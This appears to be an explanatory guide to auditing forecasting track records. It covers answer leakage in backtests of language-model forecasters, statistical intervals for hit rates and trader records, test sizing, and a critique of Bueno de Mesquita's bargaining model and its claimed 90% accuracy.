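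Some researchers instead have an AI system write questions from old news stories. These stories mostly report things that happened, so the answers are mostly "yes". One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October unless they knew the answer. A sensible forecaster would put the chance close to zero, but a model that had picked up the pattern would predict "yes" and be right.

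A model said to match human forecasters may also have copied their forecasts. For example, people began betting in May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that finds their odds online can match the crowd by repeating them.

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that these flaws inflated any published score. They argue only that readers can't trust scores from tests that allowed such shortcuts.

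### Measuring the effect of leakage

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, August 2026) tries to measure how much leakage improves a score. It begins with the usual check, which compares a model's accuracy on events before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, the auditor suspects that it memorized them.

They found that this check can flag a model that has seen no answers. They scored five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a public test for AI forecasters, using only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of their questions, where their Brier scores, measured relative to those of human forecasters, were up to 0.061 better. The likely reason is that the older questions were closer to the models' cutoffs, so their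 knowledge was less out of date.

The check can also miss a real leak if a model memorized some answers but would otherwise have done worse on the older questions. Zhang and Stadie proved that no analysis of the forecasts and outcomes alone can distinguish leakage from skill and fresh knowledge. The auditor needs something from outside the test, such as a reliable cutoff date or a second model that can't have seen the answers.

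They also worked out how much a partial leak is worth. Let b₀ be the squared error of the forecast that the model would have made honestly. Let w be the share of the distance from that forecast to the true outcome that the leaked information covers. Then:

Improvement in Brier score = b₀ × w × (2 − w)

Suppose a model without leaked information would have given 40% to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. But if the forecast would have been 90% without the leak, even leaking the full answer would reduce the error by only 0.01. Leakage therefore helps most on surprising outcomes, where a good forecast looks most impressive.

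To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie planted a leak themselves. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, further on nearly identical text, which included made-up news stories about 988 forecasting questions on which the original model had been unsure. They removed the outcomes from one copy's stories, so that it learned the same recent background as the other copy but not the answers. They chose at random how many stories each question would get, from none to 64.

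| Stories stating the outcome | Improvement in Brier score over the other copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | About 0.01 |
| 16 | About 0.04 |
| 64 | 0.063 |

With 64 stories, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. This fits the formula's general pattern, although the formula predicted a larger improvement on the hardest questions.

The researchers then looked for a sudden drop in accuracy at the training cutoff. The benefit of recent knowledge should fade gradually after that date, so a sudden drop suggests that the model had memorized answers. Accuracy dropped at the cutoff by 0.052 in the copy with the leak and by 0.012 in the clean copy. But this method overstated the effect of the leak, which raised accuracy by about 0.024 per question on average. One reason is that 83% of the planted answers were "no". This taught the model to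 lean toward "no" in general, which made its forecasts of later events worse.

Zhang and Stadie also examined several commercial models and found a significant drop at the cutoff in only one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a backtest, its advantage over forecasts that older OpenAI models had made in real time shrank by 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124) for events after its December 2025 cutoff. They call this "a contamination footprint, not an accusation". Caution makes sense because there were only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models showed a drop of only 0.034, which could have been chance.

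The other models may also have seen some of the answers. In the main comparison, the method could easily have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model. Even 0.05 is a large difference between two forecasters.

### The claims of 2024

In 2024, several teams reported that language models could forecast at least as well as people. Those models are now obsolete, and results on live questions since 2025 are a better guide to what AI forecasters can do. But the evidence for the 2024 claims had faults that an auditor is likely to see again.

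Danny Halawi and three colleagues built a system that searched for news and combined several forecasts from language models. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, they wrote that it "nears the crowd aggregate of competitive forecasters" and sometimes surpasses it. The system's error, measured by Brier score, was 0.179, and the crowd's was 0.149. These are 28% and 40% lower than the error from always forecasting 50%.

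FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, reviewed four of these papers in September 2024 and thought this one was by far the best. But it objected to the word "nears", because the system trailed the crowd by 0.03 and Halawi's team had elsewhere in the paper called a difference of 0.02 a large margin.

Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's dataset gave away their answers. To estimate how much this could matter, an auditor can assume that 3.8% of the test questions had the flaw and that the system scored a perfect 0 on all of them. Its score on the rest would then be 0.186, compared with 0.179 overall, so the known faulty questions can't have made much difference. But a leak as strong as the one from 16 planted stories per question would change the score by more than the whole gap between the system and the crowd.

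Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 questions and reported that it was statistically indistinguishable from a human crowd's. The questions were still open, so the models could not have seen the answers. FutureSearch objected instead to the definition of "equivalent", which allowed a difference in Brier score of up to 0.081. The human crowd had scored about 0.19, so a forecaster with a score as poor as 0.271 would have counted as equivalent, and so would someone who always said 50%.

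In another of the four papers, Elvis Hsieh and two colleagues compared a language model with prices on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The prices came from April 15, 2024, but the team ran the model on an unspecified later date. They relied on Google's date filter to hide newer pages, the same kind of filter that let through information about the Nobel prize.

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, released a bot called FiveThirtyNine, which searched for news articles and then had GPT-4o weigh the arguments for and against an event. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, announced that it could "predict the future at a superhuman level". The evidence was a backtest on 177 questions, described in a four-page report.

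Critics soon found several problems, which FutureSearch summarized. Some information from after the forecast dates had contaminated the test. Halawi tried the method on other questions and couldn't reproduce the result. The bot beat the human crowd only after its developers adjusted its probabilities with a formula. As with the intelligence analysts in the IARPA tournament, nobody knew how the human forecasts would have done with the same adjustment.

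The developers had tried to prevent leakage by filtering out articles that clearly contained later information. One of them said the team had screened the articles more carefully than critics assumed, and Hendrycks stood by the claim. Paleka and colleagues said the filter could also have helped the bot by removing misleading articles. If an article originally pointed to the wrong outcome and its publisher later updated it with the right one, the filter would remove it, but a real forecaster would have read the misleading version.

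The bot's forecasts looked much less impressive on a few live questions than in the backtest. On September 16, 2024, a skeptical user asked the public version of 539 about five events that might happen by the end of the month, using questions from Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting. The bot gave a 60% chance that Russia would completely ban YouTube within two weeks, while the Metaculus crowd gave 2%. None of the five events happened. The bot's Brier score was 0.295 and the crowd's was 0.051. Five questions chosen by a critic are a tiny sample, but neither the bot nor the crowd could have seen the answers.

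FutureSearch made mistakes too. It wrongly accused the center of comparing its bot with five random users instead of the whole Metaculus crowd, and removed the claim when readers objected. It also corrected a statement that Schoenegger's models had no access to current information, since three of the 12 could search the web. FutureSearch disclosed a commercial interest in the argument, because much of its work would be obsolete if a simple program built on GPT-4o could outperform human crowds. Even so, it thought the best AI systems of the time could beat experienced human forecasters, but were very unlikely to be close to the crowd or the top 2% of Metaculus users.

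### Tests for a backtest

An auditor with access to the data and the model can run most of these tests in a few days.

1. **Repeat the data preparation.** Set the test events aside first, then redo every later step, including filling gaps and choosing variables, without their outcomes. If the score falls sharply, the original test leaked.
2. **Use the figures that people had at the time.** Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001 in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original numbers. A model tested on the revised ones would have a warning that no investor had.
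3. **Count from the model's release date.** Developers can't train a model on news from after its release, so questions that were settled later are safe, provided that nobody has since updated the model or its standing instructions. The drawback is that for a new model this leaves few questions, mostly with short horizons.
4. **Check that every answer was possible.** For each question, ask whether both "yes" and "no" could have been confirmed by the day of the test. Drop the question if not.
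5. **Give the questions to a model that can't forecast.** Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 to answer questions from their wording alone, with no news. On one set of four-choice questions generated from news stories, it was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, balanced so that guessing would get 50%, it managed only 55%. A high score means that the wording gives away the answers.
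6. **Replace the search engine.** Run the model once with no search and once with a fixed archive of reliably dated articles. If its advantage appears only with a live search engine, later information is the likely cause.
7. **Compare it with a clean model.** Test a second model that can't have seen the answers on the same questions, and see whether the first one's advantage drops at its cutoff. The two should be similar in how quickly their knowledge goes out of date. When Zhang and Stadie used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison, a model that had shown no significant leak suddenly appeared to have one.
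8. **Start from several dates.** Many political questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election. A model that simply assumed a Trump victory would do very well in a backtest starting in September 2024, and might do badly in one starting two years earlier.

A backtest can pass all eight tests and still contain a leak that nobody thought to look for. The auditor should also ask the developer to freeze the model and publish its forecasts for a few hundred events that haven't happened yet, chosen the same way as the backtest questions. If the live score is much worse than the backtest score, the auditor should rely on the live score.

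## Working out how much the record can prove

A live record rules out leaked answers, but a short one can still look good by luck. An auditor therefore has to work out which levels of skill could plausibly have produced the record.

### The interval around a hit rate

Suppose a forecaster got 18 of 20 forecasts right, a hit rate of 90%. A customer wants to know what the rate would be over many more forecasts of the same kind. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time in the long run would still get 18 or more out of 20 about 3.5% of the time, while one who is right half the time would do so in only about one in 5,000 sets of 20. So a long-run rate of 70% is just about believable, but 50% is not.

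A 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the record reasonably well. If auditors calculated one for every record they checked, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A version that works well for short records and high hit rates is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the hit rate in the record, n is the number of forecasts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

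| Record | Hit rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 1,800 of 2,000 | 90% | 89% to 91% |

Ten times as many forecasts make the interval about a third as wide. Even ten out of ten gives an interval of 72% to 100%, and Lichtman's nine out of 11 gives 52% to 95%. If a no-skill rule is right 75% of the time on such questions, 180 hits in 200 are good evidence of skill, but 18 in 20 are not.

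### Forecasts that share a cause

The formula assumes that each forecast is a separate test, which is rarely true of elections. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) quotes Nate Silver as saying that, in the 2024 presidential race, one candidate could win all seven battleground states if the polls were off by about three points, which is an ordinary error. Someone guessing seven unrelated coin flips has a one in 128 chance of getting them all right, but if the seven states move together, guessing the direction of the polling error gives a one in two chance of getting every state right.

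To correct for this, an auditor needs the correlation between hits in the same election, written ρ. It is 0 if a miss in one race reveals nothing about the others, and 1 if the forecaster gets them all right or all wrong together. With m races in each election:

Effective number of forecasts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the 180 hits in 200 came from four elections with 50 races each, and ρ is 0.1, the effective number of forecasts is 200 ÷ 5.9, or about 34. The interval runs from 76% to 96%, instead of 85% to 93%. Adding more races from the same four elections would hardly narrow it, because at this correlation a single election can never count as more than ten independent forecasts.

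The 210 polled races of November 2026, in which Kalshi's favorites won 89% of the time, all took place on one night. If the races were independent, the confidence interval would be 84% to 93%. With a correlation of only 0.05 between races, they provide only about as much information as 18 independent races, and the interval is 68% to 97%. Nobody can measure the correlation from a single night, so an auditor should show the interval for several plausible values. The uncertainty is about how the markets would do in other elections, not about the 89% for that night.

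Traders' records have the same problem, because people often buy several contracts on one event. Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, simulated traders and tested which ones appeared to have skill. Fewer than 1% of the test's findings of skill were false when it allowed for shared events, compared with between 12.5% and 39.4% when it ignored them.

### How long it takes to judge election models

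Presidential forecasters get one national result every four years. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (2024), Grimmer, Knox and Westwood calculated how long it would take before a skilled forecaster had a 95% chance of being ahead of a pundit who flips a coin.

| Forecaster's true accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
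| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

The 75% row matches the record of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, which had called three of the last four elections correctly. The calculation assumes that the forecaster's skill never changes, that elections are independent, and that the pundit has none of the forecaster's information. These assumptions are generous, because real elections provide less evidence of a forecaster's skill.

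It takes much longer to tell two good forecasters apart than to tell a good one from a poor one. Suppose the favorite has an 89% chance of winning every election, and one forecaster always says 89%. That forecaster would need 28 years to reliably outscore someone who always says 50%, but 2,588 years to reliably outscore someone who always says 85%.

State results add less evidence than their number suggests, because the states swing together. Grimmer and his colleagues simulated thousands of years of elections using FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, treating its probabilities as exactly right. It would take 84 years to distinguish this perfect forecast from The Economist's 2020 forecast using Brier scores for individual states, and 56 years to distinguish it from FiveThirtyEight's own outdated 2016 forecast. It would take more than 4,000 years to show that it was better than The Economist's using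 errors in the predicted electoral vote. The simulation also assumes that politics never changes, which is unrealistic even over four decades.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician who worked on The Economist's model, replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024). He agreed that accuracy alone will never show which of several reasonable models is best, but he thought it was already clear that forecasts beat coin flips. Models based on the economy and incumbency had correctly identified the favorites in lopsided elections such as 1984 and 1996, when a coin flip would have been a ridiculous forecast. Grimmer and his colleagues answered that it would take even longer to show that forecasters beat a pundit who also recognized such obvious cases. Gelman mainly objected that they had compared forecasters with the pundit only on who won, which ignores the information in the margin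 of victory.

G. Elliott Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, also wanted forecasters graded on vote share, and expected this to show much sooner whether they do better than guessing. He suggested comparing them with a pundit who assumes that each state will vote as it did last time, which is a harder test than comparing them with a coin flip.

Gelman is right about coin flips, but good models are still hard to compare using margins. Suppose one model typically misses the national margin by two points and another by four. If their errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve, we would need about 14 presidential elections, or 56 years, for an 80% chance of showing that the first is better. Results can still show quickly that a model is very bad. Gelman's example is the models that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016.

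The economist Rajiv Sethi proposed another test, in which an imaginary trader bets on a prediction market using a model's probabilities. He expected a trader who believed in coin flips to lose heavily. This test also depends on how many separate events it covers. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), a trader who believed Polymarket's prices would have made 73 cents per dollar against Kalshi on the national presidential contest and 49 cents in the battleground states, but would have lost money on the races for governor. Both presidential profits came from the same swing, so they aren't two separate successes.

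### Luck among many forecasters

Even a long record is weak evidence if it was the best of many. If 1,000 people guess the outcomes of ten even-odds events, about one should get them all right by luck, as with the 1,000 unrelated rules tested on ten past elections. About 11 should get at least nine right. They can truthfully advertise a hit rate of 90% or more, and the other 989 go unnoticed. The same problem arises when a developer submits many versions of a model, as on ForecastBench, and publicizes the best.

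*Whether Is Not When* (2026) measures this effect among 13,241 Polymarket accounts that bet on when events would happen. About 1,030 of them (7.8%) had profits that were significant at the 5% level, meaning that an unskilled trader would do that well only 5% of the time. Luck alone would produce about 660 such accounts. The study estimates that only 1.4% to 3.8% of the accounts had real skill at timing, and it found almost no skill in bets on whether events would happen at all.

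The study then checked whether accounts that did well continued to do well. Of the accounts with significant profits on the earlier half of the questions, 22.5% had significant profits again on the later half, compared with 9% of the other accounts. So some of the skill was real, but most of the early winners didn't repeat their success.

Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 1.7 million Polymarket accounts. ForkLog reports that they judged only 12% of the most profitable accounts to be skilled, and that about 60% of the lucky winners later started losing money. By contrast, 44% of the traders they classed as skilled stayed skilled on later data, according to LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?*

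### From $35 to $2 million

In July 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, described a conference on prediction markets. One founder of an AI forecasting company said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. The blog's author believed both men.

The first claim comes from Preseen. In *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, Agarwal (2026) names the founder as Theo Summer and gives the total as "roughly $1.9 million". Agarwal led an investment in the company, so an auditor would still want to see the trading records.

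Luck can't easily explain a gain this large. At fair prices, no betting strategy has more than a 35 in 2,000,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, or about one in 57,000. If the chance were any higher, the bettor would make money on average, which is impossible at fair prices.

But the number of people who tried also matters. Jia and Sun counted about 1.54 million wallets on Polymarket. If that many people had each started with $35 and bet as boldly as possible at fair prices, about 27 would have reached $2 million. Few people stake everything again and again, so skill of some kind is the more likely explanation for Summer's profit. Skill would be even more likely if his system spread its money over hundreds of markets, as the blog suggests AI traders can.

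That skill may not be forecasting, though. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) points out that profit also depends on timing and bet size. A fast program can profit when prices are slow to reflect the news, even if it predicts events no better than other traders. Summer said he couldn't multiply his money like this again because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and similar systems were competing for the rest.

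The 25% claim is harder to judge without knowing how long the record is and how much the returns vary. If a portfolio's yearly return typically varies by 15 percentage points, it will beat its benchmark by 25 points through luck alone in about 5% of years. Among 100 such companies, about five could make the same claim after a year.

To separate skill from survival, an auditor should ask for:

- **Every account and every deposit.** "$35 into $2 million" means something different if the founder added money later or lost it in other accounts. The list should include earlier versions of the system that traded and failed.
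- **The profit without the largest wins.** Jia and Sun simulated copying the trades of successful Polymarket wallets and made $44 on 283 purchases. One trade had earned $56, and without it they would have lost $12.
- **The results of everyone who started.** An investor or a conference organizer could follow all the AI trading companies founded in a given year, including those that closed.
- **The system's probabilities at the time of each trade.** Scoring them against the market price shows whether it forecast better than the market or only traded well.
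- **Results from a later period, named in advance.** The old winnings don't count toward this test.

Preseen has some evidence of this last kind, from tournaments that other people scored. Its bot finished first of 164 in a fall 2025 tournament and third of 1,283 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, but it was about 40th partway through the summer Cup. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so large swings are normal. Two people and two AI systems from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again at that point. If places were random among as many entrants as in spring, even one repeat would be unlikely, so the leaders as a group had skill.

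### Deciding how many questions to ask

It is better to decide how many questions a test needs before it starts, because most arguments about luck begin after the results are in, when it's too late to collect more forecasts. The number depends on how large a difference in Brier score the test should detect and how far apart the probabilities of the two forecasters being compared usually are. If the forecasters nearly always agree, luck affects both scores in the same way and mostly cancels out.

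MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives a simple limit on how much luck can affect the difference between two forecasters' scores. If their probabilities typically differ by g, the standard deviation of the difference between their average Brier scores over n independent questions is at most g ÷ √n. Over 100 questions with a typical gap of 10 percentage points, the limit is 0.01, so a difference in score needs to exceed about 0.02 to be convincing. MacKay won his mathematics department's World Cup forecasting contest in 2010 by 0.002 and concluded that he had probably been lucky.

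Good Judgment's lead of 0.015 over Polymarket in 16 Senate races is also too small to show who forecast better. If their forecasts typically differed by 10 points, luck could move the gap between their scores by 0.025 in either direction, even if the races had been independent.

To plan a test, an auditor can take these steps:

1. Choose the smallest difference in Brier score that would matter to the customer, and call it d.
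2. Have both sides forecast a few dozen trial questions, and calculate g as the square root of the average squared gap between their probabilities. This doesn't require waiting for the outcomes.
3. Calculate n = 6.2 × g² ÷ d². This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d, with a 5% risk of declaring the first forecaster better when the two are equally good.
4. If the questions come in related groups of m, multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between the score differences within a group.
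5. Add extra questions to replace any that will be canceled, and fix the end date. A company that can stop whenever it is ahead will find an advantage far more often than 5% of the time.

The table shows the result of step 3. The last column uses the 15-point gap that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume.

| Difference to detect (d) | Questions if the typical gap is 10 points | Questions if the typical gap is 15 points |
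|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 69 | 155 |
| 0.02 | 155 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 618 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 2,473 | 5,567 |

Suppose a company says its model beats the market by 0.01, and its forecasts typically differ from the market's by 15 percentage points. Testing that claim requires 1,392 independent questions. If the questions instead come in groups of five about the same event, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the test requires about 2,500.

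When the number of questions is fixed, the auditor can rearrange the formula to calculate the smallest difference the test is likely to detect, d = 2.5 × g ÷ √n. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests using this figure to decide whether a test is worth running. With 50 questions and a typical gap of 0.15, d is about 0.05, so the test would probably miss an advantage of 0.02.

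## Testing a model whose workings are secret

Companies that sell forecasts often have a commercial reason to keep their models secret. An auditor can still test a secret model by controlling its inputs and scoring its forecasts.

A well-known example is the political bargaining model built by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University. The Hoover Institution, where he was a senior fellow, republished a 2007 magazine profile that credited him with more than 2,000 predictions. In it, Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, said the agency had found the model "to be accurate 90 percent of the time". The host of a 2009 public talk repeated the 90 percent figure when introducing him, according to Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game*. His consulting firm charged at least $50,000 for a project covering two issues.

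### How the model works

The original model forecasts how a dispute will end when the possible outcomes can be placed on a line, such as the level of a tax or the starting date of a law. Experts list everyone with a stake in the decision and estimate three numbers for each actor:

- **position**, the outcome the actor is arguing for
- **influence**, how far it could sway the others if everyone tried as hard as they could
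- **salience**, how high a priority the issue is for it

Suppose three parties in a coalition are negotiating a carbon tax of between €0 and €100 a ton.

| Party | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | €100 | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Center | €40 | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Industry | €0 | 50 | 60% | 30 |

The simplest forecast is the weighted average of the positions, (40 × 100 + 30 × 40 + 30 × 0) ÷ 100, or €52. Another is the weighted median, €40, which is the position with no more than half the weight on either side of it.

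Bueno de Mesquita's model also works out who would put pressure on whom. He has described the mathematics in several publications but has not released the code. Three Australian defense researchers, Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, pieced the formulas together from those publications. In their version, the Greens would decide whether to challenge Industry as follows, if they neither seek nor avoid risk:

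1. **The chance of winning.** Each party backs the side closer to its own position. Its support equals its weight times the difference between its distances to the two sides, as a share of the whole scale. The Greens contribute 40 to their own side and Industry contributes 30 to its side. The Center is €40 from Industry and €60 from the Greens, so it adds 30 × 0.2 = 6 to Industry's side. The Greens' chance is 40 ÷ 76, or 52.6%.
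2. **The value of challenging.** Winning over an opponent at the far end of the scale is worth 2, and losing is worth −2. The model treats Industry's salience, 60%, as the chance that it will resist instead of giving in at once. The value is 0.6 × (0.526 × 2 − 0.474 × 2) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.86.
3. **The value of waiting.** If nobody challenges Industry, it has a 50% chance of staying where it is, which is worth 0. Otherwise it will drift toward the median of €40, which is worth 1.6 to the Greens. Waiting is therefore worth 0.80.
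4. **The decision.** Since 0.86 is more than 0.80, the Greens challenge.

For Industry, challenging the Greens is worth 0.32 and waiting is worth 0.70, so it waits. The program repeats this comparison for every pair and estimates how much risk each actor will accept. Actors then shift their positions, and a new round begins. The forecast depends heavily on how far they shift. If Industry moved up to €40, the weighted median would stay at €40, but if it gave in completely, the median would rise to €100.

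The Greens' decision is also very close. If the experts had put Industry's salience at 65% instead of 60%, challenging would be worth only 0.72, and the Greens would wait. The weighted average would fall only from €52 to €51.

### Where the 90% came from

The figure comes from two evaluations Feder published in 1995 and 2002. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, Bueno de Mesquita (2011) says that these evaluations and a 1996 article found the model accurate about 90% of the time "in more than 1,700 cases". But in the magazine profile, Feder spoke of testing it on "scores of issues" before the events happened. The larger number may include every forecast the agency made with the model, whether or not anyone graded it.

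It's also unclear what counted as accurate. Bueno de Mesquita himself writes that the meaning of the 90% is "not as clear as I would like", because most of the published assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. Feder borrowed his terms from archery. A forecast was "on target" if it was in the neighborhood of the right outcome, and it hit the "bull's-eye" if it was exactly right. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, gives Feder's results for the model and for the analysts who supplied its inputs:

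| | On target | Bull's-eye |
|---|---|---|
| Model | about 90% | about 60% |
| Analysts | about 90% | about 30% |

So the model did no better than the agency's own analysts on the advertised figure. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, pointed this out in 2002. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had ignored the bull's-eyes, which the model hit twice as often as the analysts did. He added that Feder had found the model was right when it disagreed with the analysts.

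The bull's-eyes are better evidence for the model than the 90% figure, but the comparison with the analysts may not have been fair. Feder told the magazine that the agency's ordinary reports were vague even when they were right. An analyst who writes that a government will probably resist cannot hit a bull's-eye, because that forecast doesn't give a point on the scale, as the program's always does. In a fair test, the analysts would have marked a point on the same scale before they saw the program's answer.

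The model and the analysts can't have disagreed often, at least about the general direction of events. Both were on target about 90% of the time. If the model had been on target and the analysts off target every time they disagreed, the model's rate would have been higher by the share of issues on which they disagreed.

Bueno de Mesquita calls the people who evaluated his model "independent auditors". But in an interview quoted in *The New Nostradamus*, a discussion on LessWrong, he recommended Feder's 2002 article as the work of someone who had used the model more than a thousand times at the CIA. A regular user may judge the model fairly, but he isn't an outsider. Grading such forecasts is hard even for a neutral judge. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's early attempts to grade its own estimates, wrote that no question about them was more legitimate and "none could be harder to answer", according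 to *How Good Batting Average* (2016).

Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project objected that a 90% hit rate is no great achievement for someone who predicts that it won't rain in Phoenix. Bueno de Mesquita answered with a list of 18 questions to which analysts had applied the model, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the two Koreas would join the United Nations. These questions weren't trivial, but the CIA has not declassified the dates of the forecasts, so an outsider can't tell how far ahead they were made or how often "no change" would have been right. One question was whether the August 1991 coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. The coup collapsed within three days, so that forecast presumably covered only a few days.

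The magazine profile also cited a study of 21 decisions by the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. It put the probability that the predicted outcome was the one that occurred at "an astounding 97 percent". This can't be a hit rate, because 20 correct forecasts out of 21 would be 95% and 21 would be 100%. The figure may measure how close the forecasts came, but the profile doesn't explain it.

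The 97% appears to come from the closing chapter of a 1994 book that Bueno de Mesquita edited with the Dutch sociologist Frans Stokman. A.F.K. Organski, who co-wrote the chapter, had written forecasting papers with Bueno de Mesquita. Even a perfect score of 21 out of 21 would have a 95% confidence interval with a lower bound of 85%.

### The forecast about Khomeini's successor

Bueno de Mesquita's most famous success is a forecast about Iran that he published in 1984. He wrote that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani were in a position to dominate the country's politics after Khomeini, with a slight advantage to Khamenei. Five years later, in 1989, Khomeini died, Khamenei succeeded him as supreme leader, and Rafsanjani became president.

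According to the magazine, the model picked an "obscure junior cleric", Rafsanjani, when Khomeini had already named someone else as his heir. A critic's web page, *Criticism of Bueno de Mesquita's Theories* (2011), checked how surprising this was. In November 1982 The New York Times reported that most politicians in Tehran seemed to expect Khamenei, Rafsanjani and the official heir, Hussein Ali Montazeri, to take over together. It described Rafsanjani as the one regarded as the most able politician.

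For the 1984 paper's inputs, experts divided 100 points of influence among 27 groups and individuals. They gave 11.3 to Rafsanjani and the junior clerics, 10.7 to Khamenei and only 0.1 to Montazeri. Someone who simply picked the two most influential politicians in the table would have named the same two men.

The program may still have added something, since it put Khamenei ahead of Rafsanjani and the experts' table did not. But the most valuable insight, that Khomeini's chosen heir had almost no power of his own, came from the experts. A client impressed by this forecast should have asked for the table as well as the program's answer.

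### Rebuilding the model from outside

Bueno de Mesquita couldn't release the original code because his former firm owned it. According to a New York Times article quoted by Scholz and colleagues, he said he had published enough of the mathematics for anyone to build something close to his model. When Scholz and colleagues tried, they found significant errors in the published mathematics. One formula sometimes required taking a root of a negative number, and another contradicted his earlier papers. They also couldn't find explicit instructions in any publication for setting one of the probabilities.

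Scholz and colleagues filled these gaps with their own interpretations and reported that the resulting program reproduces his published results adequately. They also raised concerns about how much small changes in the inputs alter its answers, and about whether its answers stabilize over successive rounds.

Their work shows that the model is a real calculation that others can carry out, but not that it forecasts well, because a program can reproduce wrong forecasts as well as right ones. A reconstruction also needs to be checked on examples that its builders didn't use to choose between interpretations, since they would tend to prefer interpretations that gave the published answer.

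The researchers could not reconstruct how Bueno de Mesquita gets the numbers from his experts, and they say he has not described his method in the open literature. That method may matter as much as the code, because in the carbon tax example, a five-point difference in one expert's estimate was enough to change what the Greens would do.

Auditors who only want to run this kind of model have other options. KAPSARC, an energy research center in Saudi Arabia, has released open-source software for modeling similar negotiations. Bueno de Mesquita also put several versions of his newer model on a website, including one for academic research.

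### Tests against a plain average

The largest independent test appeared in *The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson, Stokman, Christopher Achen and Thomas König. Its contributors compared several models on 162 disputed issues in European Union legislation. Each issue had a scale from 0 to 100, and a model's error was the distance between its forecast and the actual decision. In his chapter, Achen found that the weighted average of the positions did about as well as any of the more complex models, or better.

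Bueno de Mesquita later tested his old model and a new one on the same issues and nine others for which Thomson had collected fuller data. The table shows the average error in points, with the median error in brackets. These errors are for forecasts that treated all governments as equally influential, which generally gave the best results.

| Forecast | 9 issues with full data | 37 issues with no existing policy to fall back on | All 162 issues |
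|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 21.5 (18.5) | 29.4 (10.0) | 30.2 (20.5) |
| New model | 8.9 (7.7) | 16.9 (8.2) | 22.8 (12.7) |
| Weighted average | 11.8 (12.5) | 19.4 (8.6) | 22.5 (14.4) |
| Weighted median | 29.4 (20.0) | 19.8 (5.0) | 28.2 (20.0) |

The old model, reputed to be 90% accurate, did worse than the weighted average in all three groups. If a forecast within 20 points of the outcome counts as a hit, the model's hit rate on the 162 issues was just under 50%.

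Bueno de Mesquita argues that the European Union is the wrong place to test a model of coercion. The same governments negotiate with each other year after year, so they trade votes and avoid threats. He had raised the difference between repeated and one-time negotiations in 2004 in *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles*, a response to an earlier round of these comparisons. His point is reasonable, and most of the CIA's questions did concern harder conflicts. But the 97% figure also came from European decisions, so if these are a poor test of the model, its successes on them should be discounted as much as its failures.

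Role-playing can also serve as a simple rival to a forecasting model. In an experiment published in 2002, Green gave descriptions of six real conflicts to several groups of people and asked what the parties had decided. Game theorists were right 37% of the time, and people using unaided judgment were right 28% of the time. When other participants acted out the conflicts in assigned roles, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. Green didn't test Bueno de Mesquita's program, so the result doesn't show how it would have done. It does suggest that a model can beat individual experts without beating the best simple alternative.

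### The revised model

Bueno de Mesquita's new model, the Predictioneer's Game, adds a fourth input for each actor, its resolve. A score of 0 means the actor will accept no compromise, and 100 means it would accept any agreement. In each pair of actors, neither side knows whether the other would rather use force than compromise, or whether it would fight back if attacked. Each side starts by giving each possibility a 50% chance and updates its beliefs as the negotiation goes on. The program's forecast for each round is a weighted average of the credible proposals.

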